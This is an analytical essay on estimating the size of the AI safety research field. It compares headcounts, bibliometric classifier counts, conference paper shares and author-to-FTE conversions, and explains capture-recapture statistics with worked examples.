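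Leech later said of the post that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound." That seems about right, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the numbers in a headcount. An academic who works full time on transparency counts as either one FTE or zero, depending on whether the definition includes her. Counting her as 0.2 is a judgement about how useful her work is, and adding such figures to ordinary FTE produces a total with no clear meaning. Hilton's use of the model is also awkward because he wanted to exclude indirect work, which Leech had built the model to measure. Hilton narrowed the relevant share of academic work to fit his definition, but the upper end of the resulting interval was still fifteen times the lower end.

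### From 400 to "a few thousand"

80,000 Hours reached its current figure of a few thousand by treating McAleese's 1,100 as an undercount. This at least doubles or triples the count, and 80,000 Hours has published no calculation for it. The checks in the previous section made it plausible that McAleese's technical list was an undercount of about 50%, so most of the increase would have to come from people no such list would include, or from a wider definition of who counts.

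The definition is probably wider. In 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, the few thousand are people who focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence. The article's list of challenges includes small groups using AI to seize power, easier access to biological weapons, and the welfare of AI systems whose interests might matter morally. Comparing this figure with the 400 therefore doesn't give a reliable growth rate.

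Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has said that the organisation commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, but that they remain unpublished. Based on his knowledge of the organisations, he thinks "thousands rather than tens of thousands" of people work on misalignment alone. It is easy to believe that the total is below tens of thousands, but a total in the thousands is harder to reconcile with McAleese's list, where all of technical safety comes to about 600 FTE. People who spend only part of their time on the subject would explain some of the difference.

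When Hilton published his estimate, a reader asked how many people the problem needed. Another commenter suggested a minimum of a few thousand FTE, based on the resources that similar problems had required in the past. If that guess and the current figure are both right, the field has now roughly reached that minimum. 80,000 Hours still describes AI risks as severely neglected.

### Guesses for seventy research agendas

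Leech later co-founded Arb Research, a consultancy whose *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) divides up the field differently. It sorts a year of work into about 70 research agendas, each a group of papers and people with similar methods or aims. For many of the agendas, it gives a guess of how many FTE work on them. The review covers only technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects. It leaves out misuse and policy, so its scope is narrower than that of McAleese's count.

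The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and say they are not specialists in almost all of the subjects, so they rightly give wide ranges. They estimate 10–50 FTE for unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge or abilities from a trained model, and 30–60 for pragmatic interpretability, which applies simple tools to concrete safety problems. The previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), gave a range of 1–10 for one small agenda, and a commenter who evidently knew it well replaced that with an average of 2 over the year. The range was correct, but it would also have been correct for an agenda five times the size.

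Adding up all the ranges doesn't give a useful total for the field. Seventy agendas the size of unlearning would come to between 700 and 3,500 FTE, a range too wide to choose between McAleese's figure and 80,000 Hours' few thousand. The real sum would have no upper limit, because the entry for the largest area is "over 500".

The sum would also count some people more than once, because Arb Research often lists the same person or paper in several places. Alex Cloud, for example, is listed under unlearning, inoculation prompting and emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting means asking a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it doesn't learn to misbehave more generally. Emergent misalignment is the study of how training on one narrow bad task can make a model behave badly in many other ways. If Cloud divided his year evenly, he should add a third of an FTE to each agenda. If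 the reviewers counted him in full each time, he would add three FTEs to the total. With two hours per entry, the reviewers had little time to find out how everyone divides their week.

Ten of the agendas, including those three, list individual researchers. The lists have 102 entries but only 92 different people, so about a tenth of the entries are repeats. Owain Evans and James Chua each appear under both emergent misalignment and the monitoring of models' written reasoning, and Joar Skalse appears under two agendas on learning from rewards and preferences. The proportion of repeats would probably be higher across all 70 agendas, since each added agenda can repeat a name from any of the others.

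Arb Research also labels the lists only as "some names". The one for pragmatic interpretability includes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who can't be spending much of their working weeks on it. So the names show that double counting is likely, but they can't be used to correct the FTE guesses.

The review's guess of "over 500" FTE "in some sense" covers the post-training teams at most AI companies. These teams do what Arb Research calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model during or after training, and sometimes while it is in use, until it behaves as its developer wants. That guess alone is almost as large as McAleese's technical total, which leaves out most of these people.

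There is a good case for including post-training teams in a count of alignment researchers, but their work also makes models sell, and many of them may not think of themselves as alignment researchers. In its *Methodology*, Arb Research calls the whole area "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". Leech's overlap between capabilities and safety also appears inside the companies, so anyone estimating a total has to decide how to treat it. Adding these 500 to McAleese's 604 would bring the technical field to about 1,100 FTE, or somewhat fewer if some people are in both groups.

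The review is also sometimes useful as a rough sign of growth, but its number of links can rise simply because the search was more thorough. The 2023 edition had about 200 links to papers, posts and organisations, the 2024 edition about 300, and the 2025 edition about 800. Arb Research explained, "We looked harder and the field has grown."

The more thorough search probably accounts for most of the increase. For 2025 the reviewers collected every paper on the preprint server arXiv whose title or abstract mentioned "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", and every paper by about 120 known safety researchers. They added every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of material from Twitter. Software gathered more than 3,000 candidate links, and a language model screened them for relevance. These automated steps systematically missed things, so the reviewers went through the screened links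 again by hand. They then asked 10 friends in the field to read the draft and 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

Arb Research estimates that the field grows around 20% a year, but doesn't show how it got that figure. At that rate, the 300 links of 2024 would have grown to 360. The other 440 must come from the wider search or from researchers who each produce more, and we can't tell from the number of links how much each contributed. Arb Research expects the field to eventually grow too large for anyone to compile such a list by hand, even with the help of language models.

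## Counting papers and turning them into people

Software can count the papers in a field too large to list by hand, though it makes mistakes that a careful reader wouldn't. In a bibliometric count, which is based on publication records, researchers usually choose a corpus (the set of papers to search), define the field, and label a sample of papers by hand. They then build a classifier that applies the definition to the rest of the corpus, and check its labels against human ones. To count people as well, they have to work out which names on different papers belong to the same person.

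### ETO's 56,000 articles

ETO's corpus contains over 280 million scholarly articles from five databases. Many articles appear more than once, for example as a preprint and again in a journal, so ETO merges records that share enough details, such as a title and a year. Its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and used ETO's broad definition to mark each one as AI safety or not. According to ETO's *Documentation*, other researchers independently labelled 256 of these articles, and the two labels agreed 75% of the time.

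To get more training data, ETO used its 83 small rules to roughly label thousands of articles that nobody had read. It trained a statistical model on these labels and ran it on every English-language AI article in the corpus. For 2019–2024, ETO reports 11,829 safety articles with at least one author at an American organisation, or 21% of the total. The total is therefore about 56,300, or between 55,000 and 57,700 because ETO rounds the percentage.

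The list of the ten most prolific companies shows how broad the definition is. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, is eighth with 93 articles. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list, so ETO credits each with at most 76 articles.

When ETO tested the classifier against human labels, its precision was 73.1% and its recall 79.8%. These two rates give a corrected total:

true papers = labelled papers × precision ÷ recall = 56,300 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798 ≈ 51,600

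On these figures the classifier wrongly included about 15,100 articles and missed about 10,400.

The correction is less reliable than it looks, because the test articles were not typical of AI research. ETO also published a score averaged over safety and non-safety articles, and its figures are consistent only if about 31% of the test articles were about safety and the classifier wrongly labelled about 13% of the others as safety research. At that error rate, at least 13% of all AI articles would carry the safety label, but ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports a share of about 2% for 2018–2023.

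So the classifier must do much better on ordinary AI papers. That makes sense, because ETO took some of its hand-labelled articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, where the borderline cases are. But it also means the precision across the whole corpus is unknown. If it were 50%, the corrected total would be about 35,000, and at 90%, about 63,500.

Checking a random sample of the labelled articles would settle the precision with fairly little work. Recall is harder to check. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of English-language AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. If 10,400 of these are unlabelled safety articles, a checker would have to read about 190 unlabelled articles to find one.

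The human labels aren't a very reliable standard either. Two people who each marked 31% of articles as safety at random would agree 57% of the time, so 75% agreement is only moderately better than chance.

Changes between editions can also mislead. ETO's previous edition counted about 45,000 articles for 2018–2023, 30% of them (about 13,500) with American authors. The new edition drops 2018 and adds 2024, which should have increased the American count, because American output grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024 in ETO's own data. Instead the count fell to 11,829. ETO revised its data on authors' affiliations between the two editions (*Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*). This revision probably explains most of the fall in the American share from 30% to 21%, so the fall doesn't show that American researchers are leaving the field.

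### Eight years of papers at three conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) uses a much smaller corpus and a narrower definition. It covers every paper accepted from 2019 to 2026 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers instead of a classifier trained for the task. It read each title and abstract along with written definitions, and put the paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, general capabilities, or reliability and explanation. It classed 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as safety. The size of the whole corpus happens to be close to ETO's total for safety papers alone.

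| Year | Papers on safety | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The final count for 2026 will be higher. If NeurIPS accepts about as many papers as in 2025 and the same share are about safety, it will add roughly 440 papers.

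Some of the growth may come from researchers whose work changed very little. In their own count, Silva and Oduro classify an attack on a language model as safety research, but an attack on a narrow image classifier as reliability research. Someone who switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots in 2023 would have begun to count as a safety researcher while using much the same methods. The three-conference study uses nearly the same four classes, so it probably has the same problem.

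The two studies agree closely on the safety share in 2025, with 6.1% at three conferences and 6.4% at Silva and Oduro's ten. But both used DeepSeek models and similar classes, so they could easily have made the same mistakes. Their paper counts differ much more, with 1,282 safety papers that year in Silva and Oduro's study and 744 in the other, mainly because Silva and Oduro searched more conferences.

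Silva and Oduro tested their labels by running a second model, from a different company, on a sample. The two models agreed on 98% of papers in the first screening and 85% when deciding whether safety was one of a paper's main goals. Most papers meet the main-goal criterion, so the models would often agree on it by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46 for that decision, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

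One of the researchers then judged the disagreements by hand and sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases on main goals, but in only 12 of 30 from the first screening. All 18 screening errors were papers that the model should have dropped. This check is useful, but it can't catch papers that both models got wrong, so it doesn't yield the precision and recall that the correction formula needs. The three-conference study doesn't give these rates either, but it publishes the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so a reader could estimate precision by checking a few hundred.

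### How the choice of conferences changes the total

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 216 keywords, 114 on safety and 102 on ethics. In a test, the safety keywords caught 91% of known safety papers but had a false positive rate of 41%. They therefore had a language model read the 11,831 matching papers, and it kept 6,442.

Three specialist conferences, on AI ethics, fairness and trustworthy machine learning, supplied 1.6% of the papers they searched but 23% of those they kept. Silva and Oduro also searched three ethics conferences, but only 63 of the 2,182 papers in their narrower safety count, about 3%, appeared there.

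Sources can show opposite trends over short periods. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* lists research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It showed a drop in technical work from 2019 to 2020, while safety papers at the three conferences rose from 9 to 26. Both could be right, because the conferences accepted so little safety research at the time that their counts are almost no guide to the rest of the field.

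### Most papers come from outside the safety organisations

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* also looked for organisations linked to each safety paper. Its software searched the first page and the acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model checked each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 safety papers in 2026 whose text could be found.

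The 2019 share means little, because a single paper changes it by 11 percentage points. But about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a link over the whole period, so the share before 2026 must have been about a third. The study describes the share as "slightly shrinking", but by the study's own numbers it halved. Including the estimated 10% of links that went undetected would raise the 2026 share by less than two percentage points.

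The list of organisations is fairly generous, since it includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a large funder, Open Philanthropy, which 120 papers acknowledge. Yet five in six safety papers in 2026 had no detected link to any organisation on it. This is some of the best evidence that a headcount based on safety organisations, like McAleese's, leaves out many people.

McAleese may have missed less than five sixths of the work. Many of the outside authors may have written one safety paper among ten on other subjects, and staff at safety organisations publish much of their research elsewhere.

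### Dividing the credit for a paper

Most papers have several authors, often at different institutions, so anyone who breaks down a total by institution has to decide how to assign credit. Suppose a paper has four authors, two at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at Oxford. Whole counting gives each institution one paper, which makes three in all. Fractional counting gives OpenAI 0.5 and the two universities 0.25 each, so the total stays at one.

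ETO uses whole counting in its Research Almanac. An article by authors in Texas and Tokyo counts once for the United States and once for Japan, according to ETO's *Documentation*. Adding up the country totals would therefore count some articles more than once.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used fractional counting for five companies and six American universities. They found 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025:

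| | Whole papers | Fractional papers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 795 | 438 | 45% |
| Five companies | 383 | 255 | 33% |
| Total | 1,178 | 693 | 41% |

The 485 papers that disappear are presumably the shares of co-authors at other institutions, plus any papers that the table counted under more than one of the eleven. The universities lose more, which raises the companies' share of the total from 33% to 37% and suggests that the universities collaborate more with outsiders.

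Fractional counting needs some arbitrary rules too. When an author had two affiliations, Strauss and colleagues chose the one among their eleven institutions, which slightly favours those institutions. They also split the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so the person who ran the experiments gets no more credit than someone who commented on a draft.

Another option is to credit each paper only to the organisation that led the work. The three-conference study used this method and credited Google DeepMind with 42 papers and the training programme MATS with 48. Counting every paper with at least one DeepMind author raises DeepMind's total to 107.

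### From papers to authors

Finding out how many people did the work requires counting names, because no method of sharing credit shows that number. The result depends heavily on how many papers a person must have written to be included.

In Roytburg and Miller's collection, 16,126 of the 20,690 authors, or 78%, appear on only one paper. Some skew like this is normal. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 would have two, 11 would have three and 4 would have five. Under Lotka's law, 61% of authors have only one paper.

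Safety and ethics authors are more skewed than that. A share of 78% fits an exponent of about 2.7 instead of Lotka's 2. Growth probably explains part of the difference, since someone who joined the field in 2024 had little time to publish twice by 2025. Other authors may have helped with a single paper and never meant to stay. If the exponent of 2.7 holds for more productive authors too, the count falls quickly as the minimum rises:

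| Minimum number of papers | Authors in safety and ethics | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,690 | Counted |
| 2 | 4,564 | Counted |
| 3 | about 2,000 | Estimated from the exponent |
| 5 | about 770 | Estimated from the exponent |

The estimates are based on a single observed share, so they are only a rough guide. But they imply about five authors per paper, which is realistic for machine learning.

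The count for safety alone is smaller. The minimum is the 1,233 "pure" safety authors with at least two papers. Adding the 2,328 repeat authors in the mixed category gives a maximum of 3,561, even under Roytburg and Miller's broad definition.

Matching names adds errors of its own. ETO removes duplicate names within each article, but counting people requires matching names across articles, and affiliations change and many people share a name. If four researchers called Wei Wang have each written one safety paper, careless matching counts them as one author with four papers. The opposite error splits someone who published once as Jing Chen and once as J. Chen into two authors. This adds a person to the count if there is no minimum number of papers, but a two-paper minimum excludes Chen entirely because each version of the name has only one paper.

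Another method is to count each author as a fraction, equal to the share of their papers that concern safety. Suppose a professor publishes 20 papers in a year, two of them on safety, and her doctoral student publishes two, both on safety. Both pass a two-paper minimum, but the professor counts as 0.1 and the student as 1. The total of 1.1 is closer to a full-time-equivalent (FTE) count than a headcount of two is. It is still rough, because papers take very different amounts of work and professors also teach. This method also requires a complete publication list for every author.

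### A rough conversion to full-time equivalents

The available figures for the three conferences allow only a rough conversion from papers to people. Roytburg and Miller found 3.2 distinct authors per paper. At that ratio, the 2,328 safety papers would have about 7,500 authors. If 22% of these wrote at least two of the papers, there would be about 1,650 repeat authors. Few of them are likely to have left the field, because three quarters of the papers date from 2025 and 2026.

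The next step is guesswork, since nobody has measured how much time these authors spend on safety:

| Assumed share of time on safety | Repeat authors | One-paper authors | Total FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 20% and 2% | 330 | 120 | 450 |
| Middle: 40% and 10% | 660 | 580 | 1,240 |
| High: 60% and 20% | 990 | 1,170 | 2,160 |

McAleese's estimate of 604 technical FTE falls near the bottom of this range. In the high case, one-paper authors do more than half of the work, so counting only authors with at least two papers could leave out most of the work an FTE count is supposed to measure.

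Real data could replace the first two assumptions. The study's public database links each safety paper to its page on OpenReview, the conferences' peer review website, and that page lists the authors. ETO has also released its safety labels as an overlay for OpenAlex, a free database of publications, so someone could count its articles' authors too. At 3.2 authors per paper, though, ETO's 56,300 articles would have about 180,000 authors, far more than anyone means by the number of AI safety researchers.

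### Research that these counts miss

Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, as *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* points out, and its newest research often appears as preprints and blog posts. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS also accept only 20–30% of submissions, so if safety papers do about as well as others, the 999 accepted in 2026 came from roughly 3,300 to 5,000 submissions. Researchers resubmit many rejected papers to the next conference, but those whose work is never accepted aren't counted.

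Some kinds of safety research hardly appear at the conferences. The three-conference study found only nine papers on control, which means limiting the damage from a model that might be working against its developers. It found five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them.

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities account for 55 papers, or 2% of the total, while McAleese put 17% of technical FTE in evaluations. His category is wider, and some of the same work may appear under red-teaming. But evaluators probably also publish many of their results as reports rather than conference papers, so a conference count can leave out people who work on safety full time. It can also include academics who tried it once.

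Following citations finds more papers than searching conferences does. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026), a former quantitative trader started with about 350 papers and collected about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude then picked out those it confidently classified as safety papers, and the resulting database now holds close to 4,000 papers.

A reader pointed out that the database had nothing from Distill, a specialist website that published interpretability research, and lacked two interpretability papers from another such website. The trader thinks that most of the papers in the database are not substantive, so an author count based on it would include many people whose work he considers of little use.

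Company research is especially easy to miss. OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues had to collect them from the company's website. Even then, their data seem to lack the final version of an OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback that had 13,000 citations. A reader of *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* found that its automated list left out about half of the papers by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in the period it covered. No search can find work that a company doesn't publish. Strauss and colleagues saw a steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications on generative AI between 2023 and 2024, which may have been deliberate. Researchers who stopped publishing would drop out of a count based on papers even if they still worked there.

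Changes in the number of papers also don't reliably track changes in the number of people, because AI tools now help researchers write more papers.

ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, and it has had difficulty getting data on Chinese-language publications. Its count of 6,772 articles with authors in China, 12% of the total, is therefore a minimum. Researchers there who publish only in Chinese are missing from ETO's count and from conferences whose papers are all in English.

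## Capture-recapture: estimating the people missing from every list

Capture-recapture estimates a population's size from the overlap between two or more incomplete lists. As Binette and Steorts (2021) recount in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, John Graunt used similar reasoning to estimate the population of London in 1661, and biologists later developed it to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and check what share of a second catch is marked. Researchers have since applied the method to drug users, war deaths, software faults and, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions, the number of academic articles on a topic. Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture count of AI safety researchers, although most of the lists it would need are public.

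### The estimate from two lists

Suppose that a field has N members. List A names n1 of them, list B names n2, and m people are on both. If being on one list has nothing to do with being on the other, A should contain about the same share of the people on B as it does of the whole field:

m ÷ n2 = n1 ÷ N, and therefore N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

In an invented example, list A has 600 staff of safety organisations, list B has 900 authors of safety papers, and 150 people are on both. List A includes 150 of the 900 authors, or one sixth. If it also includes one sixth of the whole field, the field has 600 × 6 = 3,600 members. Together the lists include 600 + 900 − 150 = 1,350 different people, so an estimated 2,250 are on neither.

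This formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer at all when the overlap is zero. Chapman's correction removes most of that bias:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Here that is 601 × 901 ÷ 151 − 1, or 3,585. The variance of Chapman's estimate is

(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) ÷ [(m + 1)² (m + 2)]

which comes to about 52,700. Its square root, the standard error, is about 230, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 3,135 to 4,035.

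The estimate's precision depends mostly on how many people appear on both lists. If the two lists shared 15 people instead of 150, the estimate would be about 33,800 with a standard error of 8,000, and one more shared name would lower it by about 2,000. Splitting a count by country or research topic soon leads to this problem.

The same formula can estimate how many items two classifiers both miss. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) searched a sample of 2,000 prediction markets by keyword and by meaning. The keyword search flagged 49 markets, the search by meaning flagged 56, and 30 were in both sets. Together the searches found 75 different markets. Chapman's formula estimates a total of 91, so they missed about 16. But two classifiers often miss the same difficult cases, which makes the estimate too low, so the study used it to diagnose its searches rather than as a total.

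### What the formula assumes

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives four conditions for a valid estimate. The population must be closed, meaning that nobody joins or leaves between the lists. Names must be matched correctly, everyone must have the same chance of being on a given list, and the lists must be independent. The study met the first condition automatically because it counted people who had died.

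AI safety researchers join and leave all the time. Suppose the invented field has 3,600 members in January, when someone compiles list A. By December a fifth of them have left and 1,000 others have joined, so the field has 3,880 members. About 480 of the 600 people on list A are still there, and a December list of 900 would include about 111 of them. The formula gives 600 × 900 ÷ 111, or about 4,850, well above the true number at either date.

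Matching errors can raise or lower the estimate. If a researcher misses 15 of the 150 true matches, perhaps because some people have changed employer or use a different form of their name, the estimate rises from 3,600 to 4,000. If she wrongly matches 15 pairs of different people, it falls to about 3,270.

The standard error doesn't account for such mistakes. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) tried the method on a large body of computer-checked mathematics, estimating how many times one file uses something from another. The true number was 74,660. A simple matching program produced false matches, and the resulting 95% interval was 90,654 to 91,930. The interval was narrow because the overlap was large, with 12,025 uses in both samples, but the estimate was more than 20% too high.

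Unequal chances of being on a list can distort the estimate even more. Imagine a field of 5,000 people. A thousand of them work at well-known groups and have a 50% chance of being on each of two lists, while the other 4,000 have a 5% chance. Each list would have 500 + 200 = 700 names, and the overlap would be 250 + 10 = 260. The estimate would be 700 × 700 ÷ 260, or about 1,900, because the overlap comes almost entirely from the well-known groups.

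Binette and Steorts prove that an estimate from two lists will always tend to be too low when some people are more likely to be listed than others and each person is as likely to appear on one list as on the other. In one of their examples, the average person has an 11% chance of being on each list, but the chance varies a lot between people. With enough data, the estimate settles at five ninths of the true total.

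One remedy is to estimate each kind of person separately. In the field of 5,000, the well-known groups give 500 × 500 ÷ 250 = 1,000 and everyone else gives 200 × 200 ÷ 10 = 4,000, which adds up to the right total. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes this as one of the two main strategies in capture-recapture. This strategy works only if researchers know which characteristics matter and can measure them. For AI safety, these might be a person's country and whether they work at a university, a company or a non-profit.

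Such divisions do not help estimate how many people cannot appear on any list, for example staff whose company neither publishes their work nor names them.

### Dependence between lists

List dependence, where being on one list makes a person more or less likely to be on another, is common in AI safety. McAleese estimated the sizes of organisations partly from the names on their publications, so his count depends on lists of authors. MATS fellows write papers, and safety organisations then hire some of those fellows.

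*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) calls people who reach one list through another "precaptured". It is as if a biologist kept some fish from the first net and added them to the second catch. Those fish would increase the overlap without indicating how many remain in the lake.

The odds ratio measures this dependence. It is the odds that someone on list A is also on list B, divided by the same odds for someone who isn't on A. In the invented example, 150 of the people on A are on B and 450 are not, so their odds are 1 to 3. Among people who aren't on A, 750 are on B, but nobody knows how many are on neither list. Assuming an odds ratio is therefore the same as assuming a total:

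total = 1,350 + 2,250 × odds ratio

| Odds ratio | Chance of being on B if on A | Chance of being on B if not on A | On neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | 50% | 750 | 2,100 |
| 1 (independent) | 25% | 25% | 2,250 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 25% | 14% | 4,500 | 5,850 |
| 3 | 25% | 10% | 6,750 | 8,100 |

All four totals fit the lists equally well. The interval from sampling error alone was 3,135 to 4,035, and an odds ratio of only 1.2 would put the estimate just above it. A researcher who reports 3,585 with a standard error of 230 therefore leaves out the largest source of uncertainty.

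An odds ratio of 3 is plausible for lists of people. In Jones and colleagues' counts of drug users in England, the odds ratio between arrest and probation was 4.1 among those in treatment. Even weak dependence matters. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) estimates civilian deaths in the Kosovo war at 9,691 if two of its lists are independent, and at 12,942 if the odds ratio between them is about 1.4.

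Lists of people usually overlap more than they would by chance, so two-list estimates are more often too low than too high. In AI safety the direction is less certain. Organisations hire from fellowships, which increases the overlap between fellowship and staff lists. But a professor may publish often without being on any organisation's staff page, and a government employee who tests models may be on a staff page without ever writing a conference paper. A list of staff and a list of authors could therefore overlap less than they would by chance (an odds ratio below 1), which would make the estimate too high.

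### Counting documents on the web

Dependence between lists biases the estimate much less when the lists cover most of the population. Khabsa and Giles (2014), in *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web*, treated two search engines, Google Scholar and Microsoft Academic Search, as lists of English-language scholarly documents. They couldn't download either index, so they chose 150 papers, ten from each of 15 fields, and searched both engines for every document that cited them. Google Scholar returned 86,870 citing documents and Microsoft returned 41,778.

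To match the results, they first looked for identical titles. They then split each remaining title into pairs of neighbouring words and accepted a match if two titles shared enough pairs. Finally, they checked more than 4,000 matched records by hand, found mistakes in fewer than 2%, and corrected them.

Microsoft's engine had 41.8% of the documents that Google Scholar returned, and its index contained about 47.8 million documents in English. The estimated total was therefore 47.8 million ÷ 0.418, or about 114 million. Khabsa and Giles call this a lower bound, because a document in one engine is more likely than average to be in the other. Their separate estimates for each field added up to 121 million. This helps check whether differences between fields distort the total, but it can't detect dependence between the engines because it uses the same search results.

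Dependence would change the total fairly little in this case, because Khabsa and Giles's figures put 87% of the documents in Google Scholar alone and only about 8% in neither index. An odds ratio of 3 would raise the total by about 15%, to roughly 130 million. In the invented count of researchers, the same odds ratio raises the total by 125%, because more than 60% of the people are on neither list. The lists in AI safety are probably much closer to the second case.

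### Three or more lists

A third list reveals some of the dependence between the other two. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources for this reason. Among people on list C, a researcher can count who is on A only, B only, both or neither, and use those counts to calculate the odds ratio between A and B. The usual method assumes that the odds ratio is the same among people who aren't on C.

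Statisticians express this as a log-linear model, which describes the logarithm of the number of people with each combination of lists. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) gives the version for three lists:

log(count) = α0 + α1b1 + α2b2 + α3b3 + α4b1b2 + α5b1b3 + α6b2b3 + α7b1b2b3

Each b is 1 for people on that list and 0 for people who aren't. The coefficients α1 to α3 reflect how likely people are to be on each list, α4 to α6 reflect the dependence between each pair of lists, and α7 reflects whether the dependence between two lists differs for people on the third. For people on no list, every b is 0, so their number depends on α0 alone. The model has eight coefficients, but three lists provide only seven counts, because nobody can count the people on none of them. The usual solution is to set α7 to zero.

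Jones and colleagues show how much can depend on that choice. They used lists of drug users in England in 2009–10 who were in treatment, had been arrested for possession, or were on probation. The lists named 192,551 different people. Four versions of the model fitted the seven counts perfectly:

| Assumption | Estimated drug users |
|---|---|
| Treatment and probation are independent among people not arrested | 288,000 |
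| Arrest and probation are independent among people not in treatment | 373,200 |
| Treatment and arrest are independent among people not on probation | 404,000 |
| Each pair's odds ratio is the same whether or not people are on the third list (α7 = 0) | 927,000 |

The last row, the standard choice, would mean that 2.7% of adults aged 15 to 64 used heroin or crack cocaine, which experts considered impossible. Statistical tests can't distinguish between the four, because they all fit perfectly. Adding a list of prisoners raised the standard estimate to 1,614,000, which is even less plausible.

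Referrals between the sources are a likely cause. Police and probation officers send some drug users to treatment, which can make arrest and probation related among people in treatment but not among everyone else. Jones and colleagues tested this with two artificial populations of 200,000. With referrals between the lists, the standard method estimated 173,800 people in the first population and 306,500 in the second. A model that correctly described the referrals in the second population estimated 199,800, but they could write it only because they had invented the referrals themselves.

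Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues point out that every capture-recapture estimate needs an assumption about how the people on no list relate to the people on at least one, and that researchers can't test this assumption with the data. With four lists, the standard assumption concerns ratios of odds ratios, and few people could say whether it is reasonable. For the Kosovo war, the standard assumption gave an estimate of 16,941 deaths, 75% higher than the estimate that assumed two particular lists were independent. They argue that a researcher who can't justify any such assumption shouldn't publish an estimate.

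Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment at companies that neither publish their work nor name their staff. Every list, and every overlap between lists, would look the same if those people didn't exist, so capture-recapture couldn't detect them, even with more lists of the same kind.

A less ambitious approach is to estimate a minimum. Chao's lower bound uses only the number of people on exactly one list (f1) and on exactly two (f2). With k lists, the number of people on none is at least about

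((k − 1) ÷ k) × f1² ÷ (2 × f2)

Suppose four lists name 1,350 people, of whom 1,000 are on one list, 250 on two and 100 on three or four. Then at least 0.75 × 1,000² ÷ 500 = 1,500 people are missing from every list, and the field has at least 2,850 members. The estimate is roughly right if everyone has the same chance of being on each list, and too low if some people are less visible than others.

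*Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* used a version of this bound alongside Chapman's formula to estimate how many cases the authorities were missing. The bound can be too high, however, if people on one list are unlikely to be on another, because f2 is then small. It also rises slightly when the lists differ in size. For the invented lists of 600 and 900, it gives 3,750, a little more than the ordinary estimate.

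### How accurate the method has been

Researchers can test capture-recapture on a group whose size they already know, as Binette and Steorts did with data on victims of modern slavery. They took everyone on one list, such as the 567 potential victims whom British non-governmental organisations had reported, and used only the other lists to estimate how many people were on it. They ran the test on 11 groups from three countries and left one out of their averages because its lists didn't overlap.

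The four methods Binette and Steorts compared gave estimates that were 16% to 41% too low on average, and a typical error was a factor of about 1.7 to 2. Intervals that should have contained the true number 95% of the time did so in 60% to 90% of cases. The simplest method, which assumes that all lists are independent, did no worse than the others. Binette and Steorts found these results highly encouraging, but they warn that everyone in the tests was on at least one list, so the tests may leave out the people who are hardest to find.

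*Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* (Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues, 2016) ran a harder test of five methods on simulated disease outbreaks of 5,000 cases each. The simulations varied how likely each case was to reach each of three surveillance systems, for example by patients' age or location, and added referrals. Every method was biased in at least one of the eight scenarios. In the most complicated scenario, methods that allowed for referrals came within 20–30% of the true number.

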